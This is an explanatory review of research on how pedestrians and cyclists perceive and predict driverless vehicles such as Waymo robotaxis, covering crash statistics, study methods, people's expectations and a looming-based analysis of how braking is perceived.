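# How unpredictable automated vehicles affect pedestrians and cyclists

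## Pedestrians, cyclists and cars without drivers

An automated vehicle is driven by software. Some now carry paying passengers through cities with nobody at the wheel, and pedestrians and cyclists meet them at ordinary crossings and junctions. Pedestrians and cyclists stay safe partly by predicting what each vehicle will do next. They learned to do this with human drivers, whose habits they know and whose faces they can sometimes see. For about a decade, traffic psychologists have studied how well that skill carries over to driverless cars, and how people are affected when a car brakes, waits or pulls away for no apparent reason.

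On the last Friday of August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. Fisher says a Waymo robotaxi (driverless taxi) stopped within 13 feet (about 4 metres) of her and nearly ran her over, while Waymo maintains that it would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*). Anyone in Fisher's position has to predict, without a driver's face to look at, whether the car has detected a small child on the ground, whether it will brake in time, and whether it will stay stopped while they pick the child up.

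Fisher and Waymo may both be right. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels, and perceived risk is how endangered they feel. Crash risk is the actual chance of a collision. If the software had detected the girl early and the car was already braking for her, the crash risk may have been close to zero just when the father, who had no way of knowing this, perceived the most risk.

Only some cars with automation leave a pedestrian in this position. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, explains the scale that the engineering organisation SAE International uses. At Level 2, which covers the driver assistance available to ordinary buyers, a human must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. Level 3 cars, which are very rare, still need someone in the driver's seat who can respond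 to a request to intervene. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's robotaxis, the automation does all the driving under certain conditions and needs no human supervision. Level 5 cars, which would drive themselves under all conditions, do not exist. "Driverless" here means that no human on board is responsible for driving. Remote staff may still help a robotaxi out of difficulty, but a bystander cannot see them.

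Pedestrians and cyclists are the main examples of vulnerable road users, people in traffic without a protective shell. Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2017) also include moped riders in *Interactions between vulnerable road users and automated vehicles*. They note that most fatal accidents in this group involve a motor vehicle, and that most of the group's collisions with motor vehicles happen at road crossings, where people most need to predict what others will do.

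### How people negotiate with human drivers

An implicit cue is information from the vehicle's own motion, such as slowing early or stopping short. An explicit cue is a deliberate signal, such as a wave, an indicator or a flash of the headlights. Eye contact does not fit neatly into either category, because a driver's glance can reassure a pedestrian even when the driver does not mean to communicate anything. A driverless car still has its motion and indicators, but no driver to wave or make eye contact. Some developers want to fill this gap with an external display, also called an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which uses lights, symbols, text or sounds on the outside of the vehicle to show others its state or intention. Researchers still disagree about whether such displays are needed.

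How much people lose when a car has no driver depends on how much they relied on the driver for cues. *How Do We Study Pedestrian Interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports what observers saw at junctions in Leeds, Athens and Munich that had no traffic lights or zebra crossings, where pedestrians and drivers have to settle who goes first. Across 989 pedestrian interactions, fewer than 4% of pedestrians and 3% of drivers used a hand or head gesture. Honking and flashing lights occurred in 1% of interactions. Pedestrians appeared to go once they were sure the vehicle was slowing or stopping to let them pass, and a questionnaire that about a fifth of them answered after crossing supported this. Only 72% looked towards the vehicle as they crossed, so more than a quarter were not seeking eye contact with the driver at that point.

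The team's video and laser recordings showed that drivers mostly gave way when they were already travelling well below the speed limit, in congestion or in a queue from a nearby traffic light. Yielding then made little difference to them, and pedestrians could use the low speed as a cue.

More recent figures appear in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer's survey of 15 new articles. In one of them, a verbal diary study of lane changes on German motorways, Felbel and colleagues found that 42% of communication rested on implicit cues such as movement along or across the lane, 45% on context such as the spacing of vehicles, and only 13% on explicit cues such as indicators. These percentages describe how drivers interpret other drivers at speed, not what happens at a crosswalk, although the low share for explicit cues agrees with what the observers saw in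 the three cities.

Pipkorn and colleagues, whose work the same editorial summarises, studied drivers and pedestrians in the United States. In 60% of encounters the two exchanged cues, usually at the beginning, after which only one of them continued signalling. The study analysed movement and gaze as well as waving, so a driver slowing and a pedestrian turning her head can count as an exchange without a gesture. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the scarcity of gestures in Europe. Two-way exchange on the move was least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, where the markings and signs already largely determine who goes first.

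Road users can learn a good deal from each other's small movements. In a shared simulation with drivers and pedestrians, Yang and colleagues found that drivers moved sideways away from a pedestrian when they were not going to yield and towards the pedestrian when they were. Mohammadi and colleagues modelled meetings between drivers and cyclists at a junction in Sweden and found that drivers relied mainly on the cyclist's motion but also considered pedalling and glances towards the car. Because drivers and other road users read each other's movements, an automated vehicle has to read those of pedestrians and cyclists.

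If road users coordinate mainly through motion, removing the driver changes a routine crossing less than one might suppose, and makes it depend almost entirely on how the software moves the car. Waves are rare on average, but Lee and Domeyer observe that explicit cues become more frequent as road users get closer to one another. People plausibly save a wave for encounters that motion has failed to settle, when both parties have stopped and are waiting, and a driverless car cannot give that signal.

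### The scale of driverless service and its crash record

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reported for Fortune that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets in November 2026. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

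Waymo publishes the counts behind these percentages on its safety page. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected for human drivers at the benchmark rate over the same distance, and 9 that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected. The rate for all injury crashes was 0.67 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77.

Waymo's analysts estimate the human figure from police crash records and mileage in the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the streets where the robotaxis drive most. They then raise the figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters.

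Outside researchers at IIHS also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. They took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, and kept those that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its crash rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and the rate was 4% higher. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

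Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that another reason for caution is that the software keeps changing, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure. No one was hurt, and the service on city streets continued. There is strong evidence that the cars crash less than human drivers do on those streets.

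### Why a car that seldom crashes can be hard to predict

These figures do not measure whether people could predict what the car would do. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle. The comparison therefore leaves out a cyclist who falls while swerving round a robotaxi that has stopped without warning, if the cyclist does not touch it. It also leaves out a pedestrian who jumps back onto the kerb. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists alongside the favourable data on serious crashes.

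Stopping whenever in doubt lowers crash risk but also makes a car less predictable. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* warns residents that a driverless car may stop if its sensors detect something odd. To a bystander, a stationary car looks the same whatever the reason it stopped. *Walking with Robots* (2026), an analysis of video from public spaces, notes that when a driverless car stops, it can be unclear whether it is yielding to another road user. A pedestrian who assumes the car is yielding may step out just as it starts moving again. Riders in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also called the driving overly cautious, and one described hard braking "all the time" when other cars in Wuhan changed lanes or overtook.

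In one extreme case, during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars appeared to stop in intersections and travel lanes. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's definitions should set a minimum standard for the state a car falls back to when it cannot continue. He thinks a system properly counts as Level 4 if, while waiting for remote help, it either keeps moving safely or reaches such a state.

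Crash types offer weak evidence that automated vehicles are unpredictable to other drivers. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The research abstract *Rise of the machines* reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Perhaps drivers behind a robotaxi do not expect it to brake when it does. However, the gap would appear even if its braking were ordinary, because a careful car can prevent nearly every crash in which it would hit another vehicle, and far fewer of those in which another vehicle hits it. Waymo's cars are also still hit from behind less often than human-driven ones, which is evidence against explaining the gap by erratic stops alone.

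The cars' level of caution can also change. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described Waymo cars that had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the roadway, as many impatient human drivers do. This may make the cars more familiar to newcomers, but a neighbour who had learned that they always wait until the crossing is empty would now be wrong, without having been told of the change.

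### How researchers study these encounters

Surveys and interviews reach many people cheaply and can record reasons, feelings and past experiences, including those of residents in cities with robotaxi service, but people may not act as they say they would. *Wait or cross?* (2026) tabulates earlier work, including a survey by Zhao and colleagues of 493 people in Australia, who expressed a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones. In an earlier survey by Blau, by contrast, automated vehicles made people keener to use dedicated crossing facilities. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues suspect that such conflicting results depend partly on whether respondents are near a real vehicle or only imagining one. People may also misjudge their own reasons. When Clamann and colleagues tested a display on the front of a vehicle, participants'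 crossing decisions appeared to follow from past experience, although the participants believed otherwise.

In video tasks, participants all watch the same approaching vehicle and say when, or whether, they would cross. Researchers can then vary the vehicle's speed or distance while keeping everything else the same. In a video-based questionnaire with 589 people in China, Feng and colleagues found that faster approaches and shorter distances made people more inclined to wait. However, participants in these tasks are sitting in front of a flat screen, and they don't have to walk or face any risk.

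Virtual reality lets participants walk. They wear a headset, or enter a projection simulator, a room whose walls and floor show the street around them, and cross in front of vehicles that cannot hurt them. Merat and colleagues describe a headset experiment in which a car approached at 30 miles per hour with an attentive driver, a distracted driver or no driver. Crossing behaviour did not differ between the three, but in questionnaires afterwards participants gave better ratings for control and risk when an attentive driver was present. People's feelings can therefore differ when their behaviour does not, and a study that measures only one of them will miss this. Virtual reality cannot show how people act when a mistake would injure them, and Nuñez Velasco and colleagues complain that the early photo and virtual-reality studies included no clear assessment of their own realism.

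In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human drives a real vehicle that participants are meant to take for automated. Rothenbücher and colleagues used the technique in public and found that pedestrians crossed much as usual, except when the car behaved unexpectedly, for instance by driving into the zebra crossing as they were about to step out. People often don't notice that the vehicle seems to be automated. Harkin and colleagues, in Lee and Domeyer's collection, found that only 18.7% of road users correctly identified it as automated. In a study by Berge and colleagues, 30% of cyclists noticed that the driver was missing, and 98% did once the experimenters prompted them. But prompting may affect the results, since studies that tell participants about automation tend to find that they behave differently towards it, while studies that don't tell them often find no difference. For ethical reasons,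 Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues let participants indicate when they would cross but did not let them do it. The method has a more serious limitation for studying unpredictable vehicles, because the hidden driver will tend to drive like a person, and the odd stops and hesitations of real software appear only if the researchers script them.

Observing real traffic has the opposite strengths. The vehicles, the danger and the hurry are real, and cameras can capture behaviour that people might not think to report. But researchers cannot assign people to encounters, so those who cross in front of a robotaxi may differ from those who hang back. Recordings also do not show whether someone waiting at the kerb was frightened, puzzled or polite. Much of the observational work on cues, including the 989 interactions in Leeds, Athens and Munich, concerns human drivers, so it shows what pedestrians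 are used to but not what they do when a car behaves differently.

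## What people expect an automated vehicle to do

People predict a car's next move from a mental model of how it perceives, decides and moves. For a pedestrian or cyclist facing an automated vehicle, this model has to cover whether the car has detected them, what rule it follows about who goes first, how it will move over the next few seconds, and whether stepping forward or raising a hand would change what it does. Someone can be confident about one of these points and unsure about another. For example, a pedestrian may be certain that a robotaxi must stop for people in a crosswalk but doubt that it has detected her.

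In *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025) showed 212 people a two-minute film about cars that drive themselves under all conditions, then surveyed them. Respondents were 29 years old on average and had very little experience of such vehicles. Their intention to cross in front of one depended on how much control they thought they would have, their general attitude to the technology and what other pedestrians were doing. Feeling safe and feeling able to understand the vehicle strongly influenced these factors. Because all the answers came from one questionnaire, the survey cannot establish which belief came first.

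### Habits from human drivers

People who have never encountered an automated vehicle still have expectations of how one will behave, based on what they know about cars. Hagenzieker, van der Kint and colleagues (2019), in *Interactions between cyclists and automated vehicles*, point out that road users base their expectations mainly on traffic rules, the design of the road and what the other party is doing at the time. All three are still there when a vehicle has no human driver. In one experiment covered in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), people expected an automated vehicle to drive like a reasonable human driver.

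People also keep using the old model because they often don't notice that the driver is missing. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 37 cyclists rode a 530-metre route on the university campus in Delft and each met the same grey Toyota four times. The car approached at about 10 km/h and stopped 1.5 metres from the cycle path, which left some doubt about who would go first. In half of the encounters the driver wore a costume shaped like a car seat, so the seat looked empty. The researchers had not told the cyclists to expect anything unusual. In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 37 mentioned that the driver had been missing. Another 19 mentioned a driver but not that one was sometimes missing, and 7 did not mention a driver at all.

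The researchers then explained that the car sometimes drove itself and asked the cyclists to call out, on four more laps, whether they saw a driver. The cyclists were right in 127 of 136 encounters, or 93%, somewhat below the 98% quoted earlier from a secondhand account. They missed a driver about as often as they reported one who was not there, so they were not just guessing that the seat was empty. The task took effort, as they spent 45% of the ten seconds before passing the car looking at it, up from 27% on the first laps, and slowed down slightly more.

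Cyclists can therefore tell whether a car has a driver, at least at this speed and in daylight, but mostly do not check. Pedestrians may do worse in unfavourable light. Berge's team describe an experiment by Hensch and colleagues in which 79% of pedestrians correctly reported an empty driver's seat, but only 52% recognised a driver who was there, presumably because of glare on the windscreen.

Some of the Delft cyclists who noticed the empty seat were confused, and others stared for longer or turned round to look again. They generally felt safe, since the car was slow and they knew they were in an experiment. Most said they would like to be able to tell automated cars from ordinary ones. One said that they would then expect to see distracted people inside and would not be alarmed. People can learn from such a label which of their usual assumptions to drop, but not what the car will do next.

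Knowing that a car is automated does not always change what people expect of it. In a photo experiment by Hagenzieker and colleagues, 35 people recruited at Delft University of Technology looked at ten traffic scenes from a cyclist's position. Each scene had three versions, with the same car unmarked, carrying a roof sign that read "self-driving", or carrying those words on its side. After viewing each photo for eight seconds, participants rated from 1 to 10 how sure they were that the car had noticed them and that it would stop if they kept cycling, then chose what they would do.

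All the participants noticed the labels, yet their average confidence of being noticed was 7.0 for every version of the car. Their average confidence that the car would stop was 6.0 for the ordinary car and 6.6 for either automated one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their own intended behaviour hardly varied. The researchers interpreted the results as a cautious disposition towards automated cars, but the averages are better described as showing no clear difference. With 35 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

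### The look of the vehicle

A sign on an ordinary car may be too weak a cue. *Cyclists' intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections* (Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker, 2020) used animated videos in which the automated car resembled Google's early prototype, with a spinning laser sensor on the roof. The 1,009 Dutch participants, all regular cyclists, watched five junctions from a cyclist's point of view. At every junction the cyclist had right of way, and a car approached without slowing down. Each clip ended shortly before one of them would have to brake. Participants then said whether they would slow down or keep cycling, what they thought the car would do, and how sure they were of each answer.

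Everyone saw each junction three times, with an ordinary car, an automated car, and an automated car that displayed "GO" in green. The researchers had explained that "GO" meant the car had detected the cyclist and was about to yield. All three cars moved in the same way.

| Approaching car | Cyclists who would slow down | Cyclists who expected the car to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, showing "GO" | 24% | 84% |
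| Ordinary | 31% | 79% |
| Automated, no display | 41% | 72% |

The cars moved identically, so the ten-point gap between the ordinary car and the plain automated one must come from what people believed about the vehicle. The gap is modest. Participants were somewhat less likely to expect the automated car to give way, but most still did, and they were nearly as sure of their predictions about it. On a scale from 1 (very sure) to 5 (very unsure), their answers about what the car would do averaged roughly 2.2 for the ordinary car, 2.3 for the plain automated one and 2.0 for the one with the display.

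The response to the "GO" car helps explain the pessimism. Participants yielded to it less often than to a human driver, even though it looked just as automated as the plain car. Automation itself therefore did not put them off when they were told that the car had detected them and would let them through. The experiment can't separate the effects of those two beliefs, because the display conveyed both. No participant saw a "GO" car fail to stop, and Vlakveld and colleagues accept that knowing the display could be wrong might have changed the result.

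An earlier online survey by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues found no difference in whether cyclists would slow down for automated and ordinary cars. Vlakveld's team suspect this was because the survey's automated cars, which were ordinary models with a sign, looked too different from anything people would recognise as automated. That is plausible, but the survey used still photos and Vlakveld's study used video, so the cars' appearance may not be the whole explanation.

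### News, advertising and instructions

Most participants in these studies had only heard or read about automated vehicles. Vlakveld and colleagues tested how much such information matters by showing each person one of three short, factually accurate films before the task. One stressed the benefits for road safety, much as an advertisement would. Another, closer to critical news coverage, stressed that the vehicles were far from perfect and that one had already killed a vulnerable road user. The third was neutral and covered the history of the idea of automated vehicles.

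After the critical film, about 48% of cyclists would have slowed down for the plain automated car, compared with about 38% after the favourable or neutral film. For the ordinary car, the figure stayed between 30% and 33% whichever film they watched. The one-minute critical film therefore made about as much difference as the type of car did in the experiment as a whole. The favourable film may have had no more effect than the neutral one because participants already knew the case for automated cars from years of publicity, or because physically unprotected people give more weight to warnings. Participants answered within minutes of watching, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last until their next ride.

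Written instructions can have a similar influence. In the photo experiment, one group read that self-driving cars have sensors that continuously scan in every direction and never get tired, aggressive or drunk. The other group read a more reserved version, which described the safety benefits as something "several experts" expected. Readers of the favourable text were more confident that the automated cars had noticed them than that the ordinary car had (about 7.5 against 7.0), while readers of the reserved text tended to be less confident (about 6.5 against 7.1). The text had no reliable effect on whether people thought the cars would stop, or on what they said they would do.

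How researchers describe automation to participants matters, as well as whether they mention it. Even a brief account of the sensors may raise or lower the expectation the researchers want to measure.

### Experience and testing the car

A single short session can change expectations. Hagenzieker's participants went through all the photos twice. The second time, their confidence that the automated cars would stop was 6.7 or 6.8, compared with 6.0 for the ordinary car, a wider gap than in the first round. The nine participants who wore eye-trackers also spent less time looking at the labelled cars in the second round. Participants had apparently grown used to the sight of an automated car and become more confident about its behaviour, although they had not seen any car stop between rounds.

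When people can move, some test how an automated vehicle will react to them. Tran and Parker (2024), in *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, re-examined two of their own headset experiments, one with 32 participants crossing between several vehicles and one with 25 participants who shared the street with another pedestrian. In interviews, seven people described deliberately moving closer to the edge of the road to see whether the car would respond, and participants sometimes waved for the same reason. Pedestrians step towards the kerb to show human drivers that they want to cross, but these participants were also doing it to learn how the car worked.

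The cars could not respond to the pedestrian, because the researchers had fixed in advance when each would stop. In the experiment with several vehicles, the car in the nearest lane yielded 13 seconds into the scene whatever the pedestrian did. One participant nevertheless concluded that taking a couple of steps forward had probably triggered the stops. Someone who steps forward just before a preset stop sees what looks like proof that the step caused it, and so has a reason to step forward again.

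Stepping towards the kerb to test an automated car makes more sense on a real street, where the software does react to pedestrians, but the result is still hard to interpret because the car may have stopped for another reason. Hagenzieker and colleagues raise the possibility that cyclists will go much further and deliberately create near-collisions to see what the car does.

Twenty-two of Tran and Parker's participants were confused when the cars seemed not to react to them. Many thought a car that drove past had failed to detect them. "Some autonomous cars didn't recognise me and just drove right by," one said. Another, who had watched a car stop for the other pedestrian, suspected a malfunction. When a human driver doesn't stop, people can think of other reasons, such as that the driver is in a hurry, is rude or believes the car has priority. Hardly anyone suggested reasons like these for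 an automated car, although one participant said it might reflect the attitude of the car's owner. An automated vehicle can detect a pedestrian and still keep going because it has right of way, so people who assume a car will stop if it has detected them will misunderstand why it didn't.

### What different groups expect

The experiments described so far studied cyclists and pedestrians separately. For *How do vulnerable road users evaluate automated vehicles in urban traffic?* (2024), Kevin Harkin put the same questions to five focus groups made up of pedestrians, cyclists, e-scooter riders, older adults and people with walking disabilities. The groups largely agreed. They welcomed the idea that automation could remove human error from driving, but regretted losing the chance to communicate with a driver. Most people expected to be more careful around automated vehicles, while a few could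 imagine taking advantage of the vehicles' defensive driving.

Participants differed most clearly in their expectations of other drivers. Cyclists and people with walking disabilities were especially afraid that human drivers would exploit automated vehicles that keep to the rules, and would drive more aggressively around them. These participants were therefore predicting how human drivers would react as well as what the automated vehicle would do. For example, a cyclist beside a waiting robotaxi also has to consider that an impatient driver behind it may pull out to overtake.

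The cyclists also discussed sabotaging automated vehicles as a protest against cars in cities. Harkin followed this up in *Acceptance of Vulnerable Road Users towards Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, with separate surveys of pedestrians and regular cyclists. People's attitudes to the vehicles and their intentions to cross depended mainly on what they expected of an encounter, particularly whether it would be safe and whether the vehicle would be reliable and easy to interpret. Cyclists' intentions to sabotage the vehicles had more to do with worries about the environment and data privacy, and with how they thought road users would treat one another. Someone who understands a robotaxi well may still want to obstruct it, and making it easier to predict would not change their mind.

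None of Harkin's five groups was made up of blind or partially sighted people, and research on what they expect is thin. *Including People with Impairments from the Start* covers 29 publications from 2014 to 2019 on how vehicles could communicate with pedestrians. More than 65% of the proposed concepts relied on visual signals alone. The paper also includes interviews with two visually impaired people, too few to compare with the other groups. Blind pedestrians cannot see a driver wave, so the absence of a driver may matter less to them than whether they can hear the car slow down.

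### Expecting too much and expecting too little

According to *Eye movements of cyclists when interacting with automated vehicles*, wrong expectations can make people overly trusting or overly hesitant, and there is evidence of both. Motamedi and colleagues cite research by Jayaraman and colleagues in which pedestrians expected fully automated vehicles always to stop for them. *Wait or cross?* reports that the Australians in Zhao and colleagues' survey were keener to cross in front of automated vehicles, saw less risk in doing so and trusted the vehicles more. People who think like this may step out without waiting for the car to slow down, which is dangerous if the car has not detected them or cannot stop in time.

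Some experiments may teach participants to expect the car to stop every time. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* warns that they might then walk straight into the road. In 22 of the 31 studies it covers, the vehicle yielded only some of the time, and this uncertainty led participants to watch its motion or its display.

The transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball has argued that pedestrians and cyclists will accept smaller gaps in front of automated vehicles because the software is programmed to be careful. If the software is that careful, they are taking advantage of its caution rather than misjudging it. Their prediction is wrong only when they apply it to a vehicle, speed or distance for which it does not hold.

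People who expect too little of an automated vehicle wait for a car that is already yielding, or give up their own right of way. In a small Swedish study by Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, summarised by Hagenzieker's team, all 13 participants said they would cross after making eye contact with the driver. Only five would cross when the driver was reading a newspaper or when no driver was visible. Some people avoid the vehicles altogether. In a city with prototype automated cars, one pedestrian told Reig and colleagues that people hold back "because if people cannot stop them, what then?" Residents of cities that now have robotaxis describe similar doubts about whether the cars detect them.

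Hesitation is usually the safer mistake, but it can leave a cyclist and a car waiting for each other. In about 15% of the video encounters with the plain automated car, cyclists said they would slow down even though they expected the car to slow down too. The figure was 12% for the ordinary car and 11% for the one with the display. Vlakveld and colleagues count these as safe mismatches, and allow that some participants may have forgotten their earlier answer. In only about 3% of encounters, whichever car it was, cyclists said they would carry on even though they expected the car to carry on too.

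Every clip in the video experiment ended before the car yielded or failed to yield, so the experiment cannot show which participants were wrong. On real roads, whether people expect too much or too little of an automated vehicle depends on the vehicle and the belief. Waymo's crash record suggests that a cyclist expects too little of its robotaxis if she thinks they are more likely than human drivers to hit her. She would expect too much if she assumed that they always let cyclists go first.

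### A separate model or an adapted one

People may have a distinct idea of how automated vehicles behave, or they may adjust their idea of an ordinary car. When pedestrians in Rodríguez Palmeiro's field experiment showed where they would cross, they accepted the same gaps in front of a car that seemed to be driving itself as in front of an ordinary one, though they later said they had felt somewhat less secure. Vlakveld and colleagues suggest that crossing a road is so routine that people do it automatically, whatever they think of the vehicle. The video experiment fits this, because cyclists were more inclined to slow down the closer the car came, and the increase was similar for all three types of car.

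The films suggest that people's beliefs about automated and ordinary cars are partly separate. If people had only one model, a warning about automated cars might have made them warier of cars in general, and it hardly did. But the beliefs were still connected, because participants with less trust in automated vehicles slowed down more often for both the automated car (a correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match) and the ordinary one (0.24). The trust questions may partly have measured how cautious a person is on a bicycle.

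In a Munich study, pedestrians trusted vehicles with and without a driver about equally, but in interviews they explained the driving differently. *Virtual Reality Study on Pedestrians’ Perceived Trust in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Ilic, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) reports average trust at a virtual city junction of 4.7 when the vehicle had a driver and 4.6 when it did not. A master's thesis by Vollmer (2022), one of the co-authors, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Participants tended to see differences in how a human drove as intentional, and interpreted the automated vehicle's driving in other terms.

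The two trust scores were close, but Vollmer's small sample did not pass an equivalence test, which checks whether two averages are close enough to count as the same. The study therefore found no sizeable difference in trust, but did not establish that there is none. The interviews are more informative, because they show that the same movement can mean different things depending on who or what people think produced it. A pedestrian may conclude that a human driver who creeps forward is impatient and wants to go first, but that a robotaxi doing the same is following its program or has failed to detect anyone.

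An adapted model accounts for most of this. People keep what they know about cars, including how distance and speed affect danger, but once they realise that software is driving, they change their beliefs about what the vehicle detects and why it acts as it does. A second experiment by Ilic and colleagues is consistent with this. When automated vehicles communicated only through their motion, trust was higher at junctions with traffic lights (4.8) than at those without (4.4). At traffic lights, pedestrians already know the rule for who goes first, whereas without lights they have to work out from the vehicle's movement whether it will let them go.

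## How people predict a vehicle from its motion, and when they are surprised

A pedestrian starts with an expectation from her mental model, for example that a robotaxi will probably stop for her. As the car approaches, she revises that expectation based on its distance, its speed and whether it is braking.

### How braking looks to a pedestrian

Suppose a car is at distance Z from a pedestrian and travelling towards her at speed v. If it keeps that speed, it will reach her after a time

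τ = Z/v

The Greek letter tau stands for time to arrival. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second, so when it is 40 metres away, its time to arrival is about 2.9 seconds.

People may be able to judge τ without working out the distance or the speed. The image of an approaching car grows on the retina, an effect called looming. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee showed that τ approximately equals the angle the image fills divided by the rate at which that angle grows. A car 1.8 metres wide fills about 2.6 degrees at 40 metres, and at 50 km/h the angle grows by about 0.9 degrees per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives 2.9 seconds again.

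τ alone does not reveal whether the car is braking, because it treats the present speed as fixed. The rate at which τ changes, written τ̇ ("tau-dot"), does. If the car brakes at a constant rate d, the distance shrinks by v every second and the speed falls by d every second. Differentiating Z/v then gives

τ̇ = (−v² + Zd)/v² = −1 + Zd/v²

When a car is not braking, d is zero and τ̇ is −1, so the time to arrival falls by one second every second. Braking raises τ̇ above −1.

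Braking at a constant rate d, the car needs a distance of v²/(2d) to stop. It will stop in time if that distance is no greater than Z, or equivalently if Zd/v² is at least ½. Substituting ½ into the formula for τ̇ gives −0.5, so the present braking is enough if τ̇ is at least −0.5. At exactly −0.5, the car would stop just as it reached the pedestrian. Lee devised the rule for people approaching an obstacle, and *Perceiving Collision Impacts in Alzheimer's Disease* describes it as separating soft contact from hard. The geometry is the same when a car approaches a person standing still.

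In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 40 metres from the pedestrian. If it brakes at 2 m/s², τ̇ is about −0.59. It would need 48 metres to stop, so it would still be doing about 21 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. If it brakes at 3 m/s², τ̇ is about −0.38 and it would stop after 32 metres.

These two values are close, and a pedestrian might struggle to tell them apart at a glance. The difference grows if the braking continues. After two seconds, τ̇ has fallen to about −0.67 for the car braking too gently and risen to about −0.12 for the one that will stop. A pedestrian who waits gets clearer evidence, but by then the car is less than 20 metres away.

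In *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, a review of how people time their movements to meet moving objects, Márquez and Treviño (2026) conclude that τ is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging when something will arrive. People combine it with other cues, such as distance and speed, and it fails when an object moves across the field of view and its image hardly grows. Someone at the kerb can usually use τ because she sees a car coming almost straight at her, but the image of a car turning towards her from another street grows much less.

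### Early and late braking in the Leeds experiment

*Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023) tested how 30 people respond to different kinds of braking. Participants stood in a projection simulator at the University of Leeds, beside a virtual one-lane road with an unmarked crossing, while a car without a driver approached. The car started 3 or 6 seconds away, at 25, 40 or 55 km/h.

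The car then either braked gently from the start, kept its speed for a while and then braked harder, or did not brake at all. Whenever it braked, it stopped 2.5 metres from the participant. Late braking could be severe. From 55 km/h and 3 seconds away, the car slowed at 5.7 m/s² when it braked late, compared with 2.7 m/s² when it braked from the start.

Researchers often assume that pedestrians cross because they have concluded that a car is yielding. To check this, Tian and colleagues used the same car approaches in two tasks. In one, participants walked across the road if they wanted to. In the other, they watched part of an approach before the scene went blank, then said whether the car had been stopping for them or passing.

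For cars that started 6 seconds away, the assumption was wrong for many crossings. Participants often set off almost at once, before any noticeable braking. They did so in 118 of 180 trials when the car braked from the start, 108 of 180 when it braked late and 105 of 180 when it never braked, with no reliable difference between the three. They crossed because the gap was big enough, regardless of what the car was about to do. When the car started only 3 seconds away, almost no one crossed early.

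Most pedestrians who did not take the gap waited until the car had stopped or nearly stopped, so crossings fell into two clusters with few in between. Tian and colleagues suggest that the middle of an approach is the hardest time to decide because the gap is no longer comfortable and the braking is not yet obvious. A pedestrian therefore waits until one of these cues clearly favours crossing.

Among the people who waited, more set off before the car came to rest when it had braked from the start. They tended to wait for a complete stop when it had braked late. In the other task, they also more readily recognised early braking as yielding than late braking.

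Tian and colleagues propose that people recognised early braking more easily because they accumulate evidence over time. By the time the car was near, participants who saw early braking had watched it slow down for several seconds, while those who saw late braking had only just seen it begin. Looming at the moment of judgement cannot explain the advantage, because the clips were cut so that τ̇ was nearly the same for early and late braking once the car was close. If people were noticing braking force, late braking should have been easier to recognise, because the car braked more forcefully.

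A study of drivers supports the same conclusion. Lee and Domeyer describe a simulator experiment by Mohammad and colleagues in which an automated vehicle slowed briefly to signal its intentions to someone waiting to overtake. This did not change which gaps drivers accepted or how quickly they responded, possibly because the slowing was too slight to perceive in the simulator. Tian and colleagues cite other research that found pedestrians understood a car's behaviour sooner when it braked early and lightly and its nose dipped strongly.

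### Low speed taken for yielding

The Leeds participants also tended to think a car was stopping for them when it was keeping a constant speed. When a car approached at a constant 25 km/h from 6 seconds away, nearly 90% of their first judgements were that it was stopping, compared with 65% from 3 seconds away. They were less likely to think a faster car was stopping, and the longer they watched a car that kept its speed, the more often they realised it would pass.

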